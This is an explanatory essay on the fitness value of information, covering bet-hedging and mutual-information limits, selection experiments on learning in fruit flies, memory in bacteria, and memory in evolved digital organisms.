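*The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) models annual organisms that must develop into one of two phenotypes before the year turns out wet or dry. An organism's number of offspring depends on whether its phenotype suits the year.

| | Form 1 | Form 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wet year | 5 | 1 |
| Dry year | 1 | 3 |

If wet and dry years are equally likely, form 1 leaves 3 offspring on average and form 2 leaves 2. An organism with a perfect cue would always develop the right form and average 4. For a single decision, an organism without the cue should develop form 1, so the cue is worth 1 offspring.

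In the long run, a lineage that always develops form 1 multiplies by √(5 × 1), or about 2.24, per year. It can do better by bet-hedging, or spreading its offspring over several forms so that some do well in any environment. If 62.5 per cent of the offspring develop form 1 and the rest form 2, the lineage multiplies by 3.5 in wet years and 1.75 in dry ones. This lowers its average yearly factor from 3 to 2.625 but raises its long-run factor to √(3.5 × 1.75), or about 2.47. After ten wet years and ten dry ones, the hedging lineage outnumbers the other by nearly eight to one.

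A perfect cue raises the long-run factor to √(5 × 3), or 3.87, which is 1.57 times what the best hedger achieves. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues define the fitness value of information as this gain in the long-run growth rate. Let E be the environment, C the cue, x a strategy (the share of offspring that develops each form) and f(x, e) the yearly factor of that strategy in environment e. Then:

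G(E) = maxₓ Σₑ p(e) log f(x, e)

fitness value = G(E | C) − G(E)

In G(E | C), the lineage can choose a different x for each reading of the cue. In the example the value is log₂ 1.57, or 0.65 bits. The value is also the most long-term growth a lineage could give up for the ability to use the cue without being selected against. Here, a lineage could lose just over a third of its offspring every year to growing and maintaining a sensor and still match the hedger.

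### When a mismatch is fatal

The link with mutual information is simplest when the wrong form leaves no offspring. Suppose form 1 leaves 7 offspring in wet years and none in dry ones, and form 2 leaves 3.5 in dry years and none in wet ones. A lineage that develops only one form dies out in the first year that suits the other form.

If wet years have probability p and a share x of the offspring develops form 1, the long-run growth rate is

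p log(7x) + (1 − p) log(3.5(1 − x))

= [p log 7 + (1 − p) log 3.5] + [p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x)]

The first bracket contains the payoffs, which the lineage can't change. The second is greatest when x = p, so the lineage should develop each form as often as the matching year occurs, however many offspring each form leaves. This strategy is called proportional betting. With x = p, the second bracket equals −H(E), so uncertainty about the year lowers the growth rate by H(E), the entropy of the environment.

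A cue changes the probabilities, and the same argument applies after each reading. The lineage now bets in proportion to p(e | c), and the second bracket becomes −H(E | C), the average entropy that remains after the reading. The first bracket stays the same, because the cue doesn't change how often wet years occur. The cue's fitness value is therefore

H(E) − H(E | C) = I(E; C)

which is the mutual information between the cue and the environment.

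When two kinds of year are equally likely, a perfect cue carries one bit and doubles growth in every generation, because half the offspring no longer die of a mismatch. A cue that is wrong 10 per cent of the time carries 0.53 bits. The lineage then does best if 90 per cent of its offspring follow the cue and 10 per cent do the opposite, so that 90 per cent match the year when the cue is right and 10 per cent when it is wrong. The geometric mean of these shares, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.9^0.9 × 0.1^0.1, or 0.72, compared with 0.5 without the cue, so the cue multiplies long-run growth by about 1.45. If every offspring followed the cue, the lineage would grow faster in most years but die out the first time the cue was wrong.

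A population that hedges can benefit from information that would not change a lone decision-maker's choice. For example, the sign that is right 80 per cent of the time was worth nothing to a lone decision-maker when the prize was on the left nine times in ten. Suppose instead that the two doors are two kinds of year, and that offspring die if they don't match the year. The lineage should then send 97 per cent of its offspring "left" when the sign points left, and 69 per cent when it points right. The sign's 0.10 bits of information then raise growth by about 7 per cent a year.

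These results come from the theory of gambling. J. L. Kelly showed in 1956 that the information a gambler has about the outcome, measured in bits, limits how fast the winnings can grow. A gambler who always stakes everything on the favourite will eventually lose it all, like the lineage with one form. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, credit Kelly with the first derivation of bet-hedging from information theory.

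### Why a cue is never worth more than its bits

Most mismatches are not fatal, but Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues reduce the general case to one in which they are. Form 1 in the first example leaves 5 offspring in wet years and 1 in dry years. A lineage could match those numbers with two specialists, one that leaves 7 offspring in wet years and none in dry years, and one that leaves 3.5 in dry years and none in wet years. It would have to make 5/7 of its offspring wet-year specialists and 2/7 dry-year specialists, since 5/7 × 7 = 5 and 2/7 × 3.5 = 1. Each real form is therefore equivalent to a fixed bet on the weather. Form 1 is equivalent to betting 5/7 on a wet year and form 2 to betting 1/7, and a lineage can make any bet in between by mixing them.

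Let y be the lineage's bets and d(e) the number of offspring that a specialist leaves in its own environment. The growth rate is then

Σₑ p(e) log d(e) − H(E) − D(p‖y)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σₑ p(e) log(p(e)/y(e)). It measures how much growth the lineage loses when its bets differ from the true probabilities, and it is zero only when they match.

A lineage gains the full value of a cue's information if it can match its bets to the probabilities both with and without the cue. In this example, the two forms allow that when the probability of a wet year is between 1/7 and 5/7. If wet and dry years are equally likely, a cue that is right 70 per cent of the time moves the probability of a wet year to 0.7 or 0.3, which are both within that range. A cue that is right more than 5/7 of the time moves the probability outside the range, so the lineage gains only part of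 the value of its information.

| How often the cue is right | Bits it carries | Value if a mismatch is fatal | Value with payoffs 5, 1, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 90 per cent | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Always | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

To prove that the value never exceeds the mutual information, we have to show that poorly matched bets lose at least as much growth with the cue as without it. Averaging the best cued bets over the cue's readings gives a bet that a lineage without the cue can make every year. Averaging the bets and the probabilities together can't increase the divergence between them, so this average bet loses no more than the cued bets did. The best bet without the cue loses no more than the average bet.

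The same limit implies that if a lineage's yearly growth factor in this model is 1.5 times that of the best lineage without a cue, its cue must carry at least 0.58 bits.

The limit assumes that all members of a generation read the same cue. Suppose each seed tests its own patch of soil and errs independently 10 per cent of the time. If every seed follows its own reading, 90 per cent match the weather every year, and growth is 1.8 times that of a lineage without information, compared with 1.45 times when the cue is shared. Each reading still carries only 0.53 bits, but the readings of a large population together identify the year's weather almost perfectly. Mafessoni, Lachmann and Gokhale (2021) point out in *On the fitness of informative cues in complex environments* that unreliable cues that differ between individuals can themselves be a way of hedging.

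Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, treat the same algebra as a theory of inference. They split a type's offspring number in each environment into a factor common to all types and a probability of that environment, specific to the type. Form 1 thus counts as a model of the world in which wet years have a probability of 5/7. Selection favours the type with the most accurate model, much as Bayes' rule favours the hypothesis that best predicts the data. The algebra is sound for asexual populations under selection alone, but such a "model" only restates the offspring numbers, so a plant can have one without sensing or storing anything.

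Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that selection maximises the mutual information between a population's composition and its environment. This holds only if the population stays mixed. If one type takes over, the composition is the same in every environment and so carries no information about the environment.

### The bits that a growth rate requires

In *Information and fitness*, Taylor, Tishby and Bialek (2007) ask how many bits an organism needs to reach a given average growth rate. They consider a single-celled organism in a slowly changing environment. Its growth rate f(g, s) depends on its internal state, g, such as the amount of an enzyme it makes, and on the state of the environment, s. They model a regulatory mechanism as the probability P(g | s) of each internal state in each environment.

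The argument compares how growth and information change when two mechanisms are mixed. Suppose there are two equally common environments. One cell always matches its state to the environment, so its state carries one bit of information about the environment. A second cell's state is random, so it matches 50 per cent of the time and carries no information. A third cell uses each mechanism half the time, so it matches 75 per cent of the time, halfway between the other two. But its state carries only 0.19 bits, much less than half a bit, because nobody can tell from the state which mechanism produced it.

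In general, average growth is linear in P(g | s). Mutual information is convex in P(g | s), so a mixture of mechanisms never carries more information than the average of its parts. Many mechanisms can produce the same average growth, but each growth rate requires a minimum amount of information. A cell with less can't grow that fast, whatever its chemistry. Like the regret theorems, this result applies to every design that does well enough, but it gives a number of bits and doesn't identify the distinctions the organism has to make.

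The mixing example also shows that information has diminishing returns. A cell that matches its environment 75 per cent of the time needs 0.19 bits and achieves half of the possible gain over random behaviour. Matching 90 per cent of the time takes 0.53 bits and achieves four fifths of the gain. The last fifth requires another 0.47 bits. Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues find the same diminishing returns in *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025), which models cells that take time to switch form and compete as they grow. In their model, the one-to-one relation between information and growth holds only while the overall frequency of each environment and each form stays the same.

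Taylor and colleagues applied their method to the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which makes proteins to digest the sugar lactose. Making these proteins slows growth, so the best amount of protein depends on how much lactose there is. Using earlier laboratory measurements of growth and an assumed distribution of lactose levels, they calculated that perfect regulation would give an advantage of about 1.6 per cent. A cell could get about 1 per cent with almost no information about the sugar and more with less than one bit, but the last 0.1 per cent or so required well over one bit.

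A simple on-off switch therefore does nearly as well as perfect regulation. Cells with finer control could still outcompete those with the switch over thousands of generations. Lactose makes only about a 10 per cent difference to growth in these experiments. For a nutrient the cell couldn't grow without, Taylor and colleagues estimate that the gap between one bit and two would be about 1 per cent, which selection could act on much faster.

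Near maximum growth, a cell that has to control D genes needs another D/2 bits each time it halves its remaining shortfall in growth, which is half a bit for one gene and five bits for ten. Because of noise, the level of a single gene's product can carry less than three bits, and usually less than two, so Taylor and colleagues suggest that cells may be using nearly all the information their genes can transmit. They present this as a conjecture because nobody had measured growth and information together in the same cells.

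Tkačik and Bialek (2014) conclude in *Information processing in living systems* that any real goal an organism has requires a minimum number of bits of information, although collecting bits can't itself be the goal. They add that this requirement matters only if bits are hard to get. If they are, selection for better performance also favours mechanisms that get more bits from the same resources.

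A more complicated environment doesn't always require more memory. In *The evolution of lossy compression*, Marzen and DeDeo (2015) assign a level of harm to each possible confusion between two states of the world. Mistaking a tiger for a bush is very harmful, while mistaking a tiger for a lion may not matter. As the number of states grows, so does the number of harmless confusions, and an organism can store states that are harmless to confuse as a single state. In one version of the model, an organism that tolerates 1 per cent of the average harm from random guessing never needs more than 6.6 bits, however many states there are, and one that tolerates only 0.1 per cent never needs more than 10 bits.

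The limit disappears if mistaking any state for another does at least some minimum harm and the organism must keep its average harm below that minimum. With N equally likely states, it needs at least (1 − D/d) log₂ N bits, where D is the average harm it tolerates and d is the minimum. If D is half of d, the organism needs at least 5 bits for about a thousand states and 10 for about a million. Marzen and DeDeo predict that organisms in increasingly complex environments will evolve towards the boundary between the two cases, where they can only just make the finest distinctions.

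### Doing without a sensor

An organism's state can carry information about its environment even if the organism senses nothing. Taylor and colleagues note that cells in the right state for their environment grow faster, so after a while they make up most of the population. Because of this selection, someone who sampled the cells could infer the environment from their states.

Random switching between forms relies on this effect. Some bacteria, for example, occasionally enter a slow-growing state in which antibiotics kill them less easily. This switching slows the population's growth, but if an antibiotic arrives, a few cells are already in that state.

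In 2005, Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler compared random switching with sensing in environments that usually last for many generations. The best rates of switching between forms match the environment's statistics. The best rate of switching from one form to another is the probability that the environment suited to the second form comes next, divided by the average duration of the environment suited to the first. *Schooled by Selection* (2005), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, points out that a population whose switching rates don't fit its environment loses growth in proportion to a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as does a lineage that makes the wrong bets.

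A sensor uses resources all the time but helps mainly when the environment changes. Suppose two environments alternate, the right form's growth rate exceeds the wrong form's by 1 per day, and a cell with a sensor switches form at once. By Kussell and Leibler's formula, the sensor is better than random switching if it lowers the growth rate by less than about 0.05 per day when each environment lasts 100 days on average, or less than about 0.007 when each lasts 1,000 days. Random switching is therefore better when changes are rare, and a sensor is worth more when the next environment is harder to predict.

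Switching also gives a lineage a memory of past weather, although no plant senses or learns anything. Suppose a mismatch is fatal and each year has a 90 per cent chance of being like the last. Every surviving parent has the form that suited last year's weather, so its form records that weather. If 90 per cent of the offspring copy the parent's form and 10 per cent switch, the lineage grows about 1.45 times as fast as one that ignores the past. A cue that errs 10 per cent of the time gives exactly the same gain.

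Cells can also store memory in chemical marks that they pass on when they divide. *Optimized Bacteria are Environmental Prediction Engines* (Marzen, 2018) shows that the maximum growth rate rises linearly with the information these marks carry about future environments. A perfect record of the past therefore allows no faster growth than a summary that predicts equally well. Bartlett and colleagues describe a proposed experiment on simple self-copying molecules in changing light. A mixture that still reflects the previous conditions should produce more copies, with the increase proportional to the information one environment carries about the next.

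Hedging and sensing are often hard to tell apart in nature. Some seeds of desert annuals may stay dormant for a year or more after others from the same plant have germinated. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues note that this variation could be random, a response to cues, or both.

A cue also loses value when an organism has too few forms to make use of it. In an example from Mafessoni and colleagues, a season brings no storms with probability 1/4, one storm with probability 1/2 and two storms with probability 1/4. A seed that germinates leaves 4 offspring after one storm but only 1 after none or two, while a dormant seed always counts as 2. A perfect forecast carries 1.5 bits of information. Half a bit of this is useless because it only distinguishes no storms from two, and dormancy is best in both cases. The remaining bit adds only 0.42 bits of growth, because dormant seeds do fairly well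 even without the forecast.

Uncertainty can itself reduce the number of forms. Suppose each of n equally likely environments has a specialist that leaves one offspring there and none elsewhere, while a generalist leaves 0.2 everywhere. A lineage that hedges among the specialists multiplies by 1/n. With four environments this is 0.25, so hedging is better than the generalist. With eight it is 0.125, and the generalist takes over. A perfect cue then carries 3 bits but is worth only 2.3. Mafessoni and colleagues prove that mutual information remains an upper limit in all such cases. They use this limit to estimate the value of timing cues to a seashore midge, which has to emerge as an adult at the right tide. The cues could be worth at most about 5 bits over its life, or a 32-fold gain.

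### When learning evolves

A cue of this kind has the same meaning in every generation, so selection can build in the response to it. An animal that learns has to work out the right response during its own life. The best-known account of when learning helps comes from the behavioural ecologist David Stephens, who argued in 1991 that it is advantageous when events change between generations but are regular within each one. Bergman and Feldman summarise his argument in *On the Evolution of Learning* (1994).

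Suppose an insect visits ten flowers in a meadow where only one of two colours contains nectar. One type of insect inherits a fixed colour preference. The other picks its first flower at random and uses the remembered result to choose the rest, but building and maintaining the brain to do this lowers its payoff by 1. Different insects live in different meadows in the same year, so the type with the higher arithmetic mean payoff spreads.

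| Which colour has nectar | Fixed preference | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every generation | 10 | 8.5 |
| Random for each insect, constant during its life | 5 | 8.5 |
| Random at every visit | 5 | 4 |

In the first row, the insect already inherits the right answer. In the last, what it learns is out of date by the next visit. Learning does better only in the middle row, and only if the insect lives long enough. With n visits and a brain that lowers the payoff by k, the learner averages n − ½ − k and the non-learner n/2, so the insect must make more than 1 + 2k visits, which is three in this example. Learning can still do better when the change between generations is only partial. With ten visits, it does so whenever the inherited preference is right in fewer than 85 per cent of meadows. As Eliassen (2009) notes of foraging animals, the knowledge must also change behaviour in a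 way that raises fitness.

Biologists have tested Stephens's account with selection experiments on fruit flies. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, tested a similar idea on trained networks. A network can store an answer permanently in its weights, which is like inheriting it, or take the answer from examples in its current input, which is like learning it within a lifetime. In one task, the network saw two labelled handwritten characters and had to label a third image that matched one of them. The researchers varied how often the correct labels changed during training and how often the examples were labelled correctly. To find out which source a network used, they gave it examples whose labels contradicted the ones that were correct at the time.

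Networks mostly used their weights when the labels were stable, and mostly used the examples when the labels changed and the examples were reliable. However, when the examples were always right, the networks kept using them even if the labels never changed. Biologists would expect selection to remove an ability that takes resources to maintain once an organism no longer needs it. Ku and colleagues suggest that using the examples may take a network almost no resources, or that memorizing 1,623 characters may be too hard. In a second task, predicting points on a curve, some networks relied on their weights at first and used the examples only later. What a network learns first therefore depends on which method is easier to acquire as well as on which is better in the end.

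The insect could also learn from others. *The forces at hand* (Le, 2026) examines whether this is a new reason why selection would favour learning. Each simulated individual has 20 traits, each of which is either inherited as 0 or 1 or left open. It has up to 1,000 attempts to guess all the open traits correctly, and the sooner it succeeds, the fitter it is. A wrong inherited trait can't be corrected and reduces fitness to the minimum. Individuals can bias their guesses towards what successful members of the previous generation did. In each generation, the correct value of one trait flips with probability ψ.

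Leaving one more trait open has an expected benefit of

(ψ/20) × (fitness of a successful learner − minimum fitness)

because an open trait protects the individual if that trait is the one that flips. Against this, the individual has one more trait to guess. Copying others makes the guessing quicker, but if ψ is zero there is no benefit for it to increase. In the simulations with no environmental change, selection worked against open traits in all 132 runs, however much individuals copied. When the environment did change, selection came to favour open traits, and it did so at a lower rate of change the more individuals copied. Copying was still essential to this outcome. Without it, only a quarter of the populations still contained successful individuals at the end when a trait flipped once in 200 generations on average, and at higher rates almost none did.

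Earlier studies counted the traits still open to learning at the end of a simulation and took a high number as evidence that selection favoured learning. In Le's unchanging environment, copying raised the share of open traits from 17 to 33 per cent, although selection was still removing them, only more slowly. In longer runs, each trait ended up open in nearly all of the population or nearly none of it. Chance produces this pattern when selection is too weak to finish removing open traits. An ability to learn can therefore persist in a population that would do slightly better without it.

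Le also let the tendency to copy evolve. On a fitness scale from 1 to 20, the quarter of individuals who paid most attention to others averaged 19.93 and the quarter who paid least averaged 19.69, so selection favoured attention. But when Le fixed the level of attention for a whole population, average fitness hardly differed between no attention and 80 per cent attention, and at full attention it fell to 16.8. In an earlier model by Alan Rogers, copiers likewise spread by using information that others had produced, but left the population no fitter.

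## Selection experiments on flies and bacteria

Population models predict when learning should spread, but they are hard to test on wild animals. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that comparisons rest on assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable. Experimental evolution avoids this problem because researchers set the conditions in which a population breeds. They keep control populations in other conditions and compare the two after a number of generations.

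In selective breeding, the breeder tests each animal's learning and lets only the best learners reproduce, which can produce good learners that are otherwise unhealthy. In experimental evolution, by contrast, better learning spreads only if the animals that have it leave more offspring overall.

### Flies that had to remember a taste

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2002, and Mery (2003) describes it in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*. They started with about 2,000 wild fruit flies from Basel and divided the flies' descendants into eight selected and eight control populations. In each generation, 150 adults from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage with a dish of orange juice and a dish of pineapple juice, both set with agar, where the females could lay eggs.

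For the first three hours, one of the dishes given to the selected flies also contained quinine. Flies dislike its taste so much that they laid less than 2 per cent of their eggs there. The researchers then put in fresh dishes without quinine, and replaced these after another three hours. They bred the next generation from 250 eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had never been bitter, so a female that still avoided the other fruit had more offspring. The bitter fruit was pineapple in odd-numbered generations and orange in even-numbered ones, so an inherited preference for either fruit would help in one generation and hurt in the next. The control flies went through the same routine without quinine.

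This task has the same structure as the corridor, because the quinine, like the sign, is gone by the time the choice matters. In the early generations, the quinine had no detectable effect on where the flies later laid their eggs. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies consistently laid more eggs on the correct fruit than the controls did. When Mery and Kawecki left out the quinine, the two groups made similar choices, so the selected flies had not evolved a new inherited preference.

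The selected flies had become faster learners with better memories. A single 45-minute exposure to a bitter fruit changed their later choices, whereas the controls needed three exposures to learn to avoid pineapple and five to learn to avoid orange. After seven exposures, both groups avoided the fruit equally. The selected flies therefore probably didn't just find quinine more unpleasant, since that should have made their final avoidance stronger. In a separate test, both groups avoided the fruit equally right after five exposures. Two hours later, Mery and Kawecki could no longer detect any effect in the controls, but the selected flies still avoided the fruit after three hours.

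Mery and Kawecki estimate that by generation 23 better learning gave the selected flies a 15 per cent advantage in geometric mean fitness, if a fly's contribution to the next generation is proportional to the share of its eggs on the correct fruit. A fairly small change in behaviour could produce this advantage. Without training, the flies laid about 58 per cent of their eggs on orange, so the share on the correct fruit would alternate between 58 and 42 per cent, with a geometric mean of 49.4 per cent. Increasing the correct share by a little over seven percentage points in every generation would raise the mean to 56.7 per cent.

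Insecticide accidentally killed many of the flies in generation 27, so the researchers suspended selection for five generations to let the populations recover. This pause also served as a rough test of what happens without selection. Afterwards, the selected flies had lost part of their advantage, though some of this loss may have been due to chance because a few populations had become very small.

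The researchers had made remembering advantageous by choosing which eggs to keep. *Associative Learning in Insects*, by Hollis and Guillette, describes an experiment in which the benefit came from the food itself. Grasshoppers had two foods, one more nutritious than the other. For one group, the more nutritious food kept the same place, taste and colour, while for the other group these cues changed at random. The group that could learn from the cues grew faster and put on 15 per cent more fat.

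### How general the improvement was

The selected flies also learned better with apple and tomato, which they had never encountered during selection. Kawecki reports in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that they were also better at avoiding an odour that had accompanied violent shaking. They remembered this odour better than the controls after 24 hours, although the original task required them to remember a fruit for only about six hours.

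In the shaking test, the researchers delivered the odours and the shaking to flies in a tube, so the flies did nothing to obtain the information. The original task did not require them to seek information either, because a female could taste the quinine while looking for somewhere to lay her eggs. Selection had therefore improved how the flies stored and used what they happened to experience. The experiment doesn't show that they had learning as a goal or would make an extra effort to learn something.

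Insects have also responded to selection on other tasks. Male fruit flies learn to recognise females that will not mate. Kawecki describes an experiment in which the sexes spent two weeks together in each generation in some populations and only 18 hours in others. After 21 generations, males from the two-week populations were better at this kind of learning. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* (2018) describes the selective breeding of a small wasp that lays its eggs in the pupae of other insects. Females found pupae on a yellow or a blue background, and only those that chose the same colour a day later were used to breed the next generation. Learning improved in all four selected lines within ten generations.

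But one breeding attempt failed to produce flies that were better at avoiding an odour associated with shaking. Even when better learning would be useful, selection can produce it only if the population contains suitable genetic variation.

### What better learning costs the flies

The flies from Basel became markedly better learners in about seven months, so they had suitable variation. Better learning must therefore have had some disadvantage in the wild, or too little benefit, because otherwise natural selection would probably have favoured it already.

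Mery and Kawecki found that larvae from the selected populations competed less well when food was short. They put ten eggs from a selected or a control population into a vial with ten eggs from a white-eyed laboratory strain, and counted the adults that emerged. With plenty of yeast, larvae from the selected and control populations survived equally well. When food was short, flies from the control populations made up about 80 per cent of the survivors, and flies from the selected populations only about 55 per cent. Crosses between different selected populations did just as badly, which rules out inbreeding as the explanation. Because the disadvantage affects larvae, it does not depend on whether a fly learns anything as an adult.

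The selected flies also aged faster, with females living 15 per cent shorter lives than the controls and males 10 per cent shorter. In the other direction, *Learning Ability and Longevity* (Burger, Kolss and colleagues, 2008) found that flies selected for long life learned almost 40 per cent less well when young. Kawecki thinks the effect on larvae matters more in nature, where few flies live long enough to show signs of ageing. Flies selected to grow on very poor food also became worse learners. However, two experiments found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasites that attack the larvae.

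Using the ability to learn may itself reduce egg-laying. After 57 generations of selection, Mery and Kawecki took flies from five selected and five control populations and trained half of them every day for 24 days, changing the bitter fruit each day. In the selected populations, trained flies gradually came to lay fewer eggs than untrained ones. Training had no such effect on the controls, which learned little from it. Towards the end, egg-laying had fallen most in the selected populations that still learned best (a correlation of about −0.93).

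That correlation is based on only five populations, and just two of them showed a clear fall in egg-laying when analysed separately. The selected flies might also have been more sensitive to quinine's toxic effects, although earlier tests had found no sign that they reacted to it more strongly. Mery favours the explanation that storing and replacing memories uses energy and protein that would otherwise go into eggs. Other research has linked forming a long-term memory to a shorter life. If Mery is right, learning could be a disadvantage in an environment that changes too often during an animal's life, even if the animal can keep up with the changes.

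### Where learning evolved and where a fixed preference did

Stephens's model distinguishes change between generations from regularity within a lifetime. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested a related distinction with a version of Mery and Kawecki's procedure. They varied how reliably a fly's experience indicated the better choice and how consistently the same choice was better. Dunlap's thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports that after 30 generations the combination of these two factors determined whether learning evolved.

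In Hollis and Guillette's summary, learning evolved only where experience was a more reliable guide than a fixed behaviour. Likewise, the sign in the corridor was useful only where it was more reliable than a fixed behaviour. For example, if quinine correctly identifies the worse fruit eight times in ten, a fly should learn from it when orange is the better fruit six times in ten, but should always choose orange when orange is better nine times in ten. The environment changes in both cases, so change alone does not favour learning.

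In a second experiment in the thesis, Dunlap varied the reliability of odours and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable odours learned better about odours than colours, and flies from environments with reliable colours did the reverse. Selection can therefore affect which information an animal learns from, as well as how well it learns. Dunlap's laboratory later used its evolved populations to study the costs and mechanisms of learning, but lost them during the pandemic. According to Cognition on the Wing's page *experimental evolution of cognition*, the researchers are still analysing the data.

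Mery and Kawecki found that learning can evolve even when the best choice never changes. In some of their fly populations, orange was the correct fruit in every generation, and in others pineapple always was. In half of the populations in each group, the flies could also learn which fruit was correct because the other one contained quinine. These populations evolved better learning, although by Dunlap and Stephens's rule learning should have had no advantage, since a fixed preference for the correct fruit would have been perfectly reliable.

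This is probably because the flies didn't have a strong fixed preference to begin with. Their ancestors laid only about 57 per cent of their eggs on orange, so a fly that learned to avoid pineapple could do much better than most of its competitors. Selection favours the best design present in the population, so learning can spread before a better fixed design appears.

Learning also affected how quickly that fixed preference evolved. When orange was always correct, populations that could learn evolved a weaker inherited preference for it than populations that could not, but when pineapple was always correct, they evolved a stronger one.

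Kawecki suggests an explanation based on the flies' initial preference. If two flies both prefer the correct fruit slightly, the one with the weaker preference has more room to improve by learning, so learning makes the two more alike and harder for selection to distinguish. If both prefer the wrong fruit, the less biased fly will try the correct fruit more often and change its choice more readily, so learning makes the two less alike. The flies started with a slight preference for orange, so the first case would apply to the orange populations and the second to the pineapple populations. Kawecki presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't rule out other explanations.

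Hollis and Guillette question whether such experiments show why learning evolves. Researchers have found learning in many kinds of insects, including antlion larvae, which seem to have little need for it because they mostly wait for prey to come to them. Hollis and Guillette argue that any nervous system can learn, and that models like Dunlap and Stephens's may instead describe when selection overrides this ability. Mery's control flies are consistent with the claim that any nervous system can learn, since they could learn with enough training. The experiments therefore don't show how learning began, but they do show that selection can strengthen it, since the selected flies became better learners than their ancestors.

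### Bacteria that have met a sugar before

A bacterium's past can affect what it does, even though it has no nervous system. When *E. coli* has to switch from glucose to lactose because the glucose has run out, it usually stops growing for a while as it makes the proteins for taking up and digesting lactose. Lambert and Kussell (2014), in *Memory and Fitness Optimization of Bacteria under Fluctuating Environments*, studied this lag by growing cells in tiny channels and switching their food supply repeatedly between the two sugars.

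The lag was much shorter if lactose returned within about one to ten generations. The lactose proteins are stable, so when a cell divides, its daughters inherit some of them and can start using lactose sooner. Lambert and Kussell call this phenotypic memory. They also found that the genes for these proteins stay active for a time after the lactose is gone, which they call response memory.

A cell needs very little of the protein to benefit. Julou, Zweifel and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulations of sensorless bacteria drive fitness in fluctuating environments*, found that cells with any remaining activity of the lactose genes had short lags, while cells with none had long lags because they couldn't detect the lactose. Suppose a cell has 1,000 copies of a protein, makes no more, and shares them at random between its daughters at each division. After ten divisions, its descendants have about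 one copy each on average, and more than a third have none. By then the descendants are losing both their memory of lactose and their ability to detect its return.

These inherited proteins count as memory in the broad sense, but the bacteria already had this memory before Lambert and Kussell's experiment. The experiment shows that the memory is useful when lactose returns soon enough, but not that selection made the proteins stable because of this benefit.

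When researchers did let *E. coli* evolve on glucose and lactose, a different solution spread. *Adaptive Evolution of the Lactose Utilization Network in Experimentally Evolved Populations* reports mutations in the gene for the protein that normally keeps the lactose genes off, and in the DNA where that protein binds. In populations switched between the two sugars, these mutations shortened the lag when lactose returned. In populations given both sugars at once, they removed the lag between using up the glucose and starting on the lactose.

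Mutations of this type let the cell make its lactose proteins even when there is no lactose, so it doesn't need to remember whether it has met lactose before. Making unneeded proteins slows growth, but this can be worthwhile if lactose returns often enough. A selection experiment that produces memory therefore shows that memory was a successful solution in those conditions, but other solutions may have worked too.

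Bet-hedging is another alternative. *Shifting Sugars and Shifting Paradigms* describes populations of the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* that split into two groups when glucose runs out and only cellobiose remains. One group switches to cellobiose and keeps growing, while the other stops growing. If a third sugar, galactose, then appears, the group that had stopped grows faster than the other. The population is prepared for either outcome, although no cell has any information about which will occur.

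### Responding before the change

Some microbes respond to one change by preparing for another that usually follows it. Brunke and Hube (2014), in *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections*, call this adaptive prediction. For example, a microbe may prepare to collect scarce iron while it still has plenty. This makes sense if its surroundings are a sign that iron will soon run short, though it can look like a mistake.

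Tagkopoulos and colleagues looked for this kind of anticipation in *E. coli* in 2008. *The cognitive cell* explains their reasoning. The bacterium warms to as much as 37°C when it enters a mammal's mouth, and oxygen falls sharply when it later reaches the gut, so warming is an early sign that oxygen will soon be scarce. A cell that reacted only to its present conditions would not prepare for low oxygen just because it had become warmer.

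In the experiment, *E. coli*'s genes responded to temperature and oxygen in a linked way that matched how the two change as the bacteria enter the gut. According to *Reconstruction of the Core and Extended Regulons of Global Transcription Factors*, the bacteria rapidly lost this link in an environment where temperature and oxygen varied independently. This is good evidence that the link existed because it was useful. If it had been an unavoidable result of the cell's chemistry, the bacteria could not have lost it so easily.

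*Reconstruction of the Core and Extended Regulons* calls this associative learning, but no individual bacterium has to learn that low oxygen follows warmth. Selection built the association into the genes over many generations, and later removed it in the same way. A bacterium that inherits the link can keep responding to warmth in the same way even if low oxygen never follows, whereas one of Mery's selected flies could learn in 45 minutes which fruit to avoid.

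## Memory and exploration in simulated evolution and reinforcement learning

Biologists usually have to infer what a fly or a bacterium has stored from what it does next. In a computer simulation, researchers can record an agent's entire internal state at every step, so they can select agents purely for their results and then look for memory inside the successful ones.

### Digital organisms

Avida is a research platform in which small computer programs called digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Organisms that copy themselves faster tend to leave more descendants, and they can speed up by completing tasks. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) gave each organism its own grid with a path of food across it. The organism could sense only the cell it was on, which held food, food with a sign for a left or right turn, or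 nothing. Each new path cell it reached doubled its speed bonus, and each step off the path cancelled one doubling.

An organism can follow such a path by reflex, turning left at one sign and right at the other. Grabowski (2009), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Memory Use in Navigation*, designed other paths that require memory. On a "cue-once" path, only the first turn has a left or right sign. Every later turn has the same neutral sign, which means "turn the same way as before". This is like the corridor, except that the agent has to use the remembered sign several times. Some organisms evolved to store this bit for the rest of their lives. On irregular paths, a new left or right sign could appear at unpredictable points, and some organisms evolved to replace the old bit with the new one.

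In environments of this kind, memory evolved only when it gave a large advantage. Many organisms did surprisingly well without it, though the best strategies used memory.

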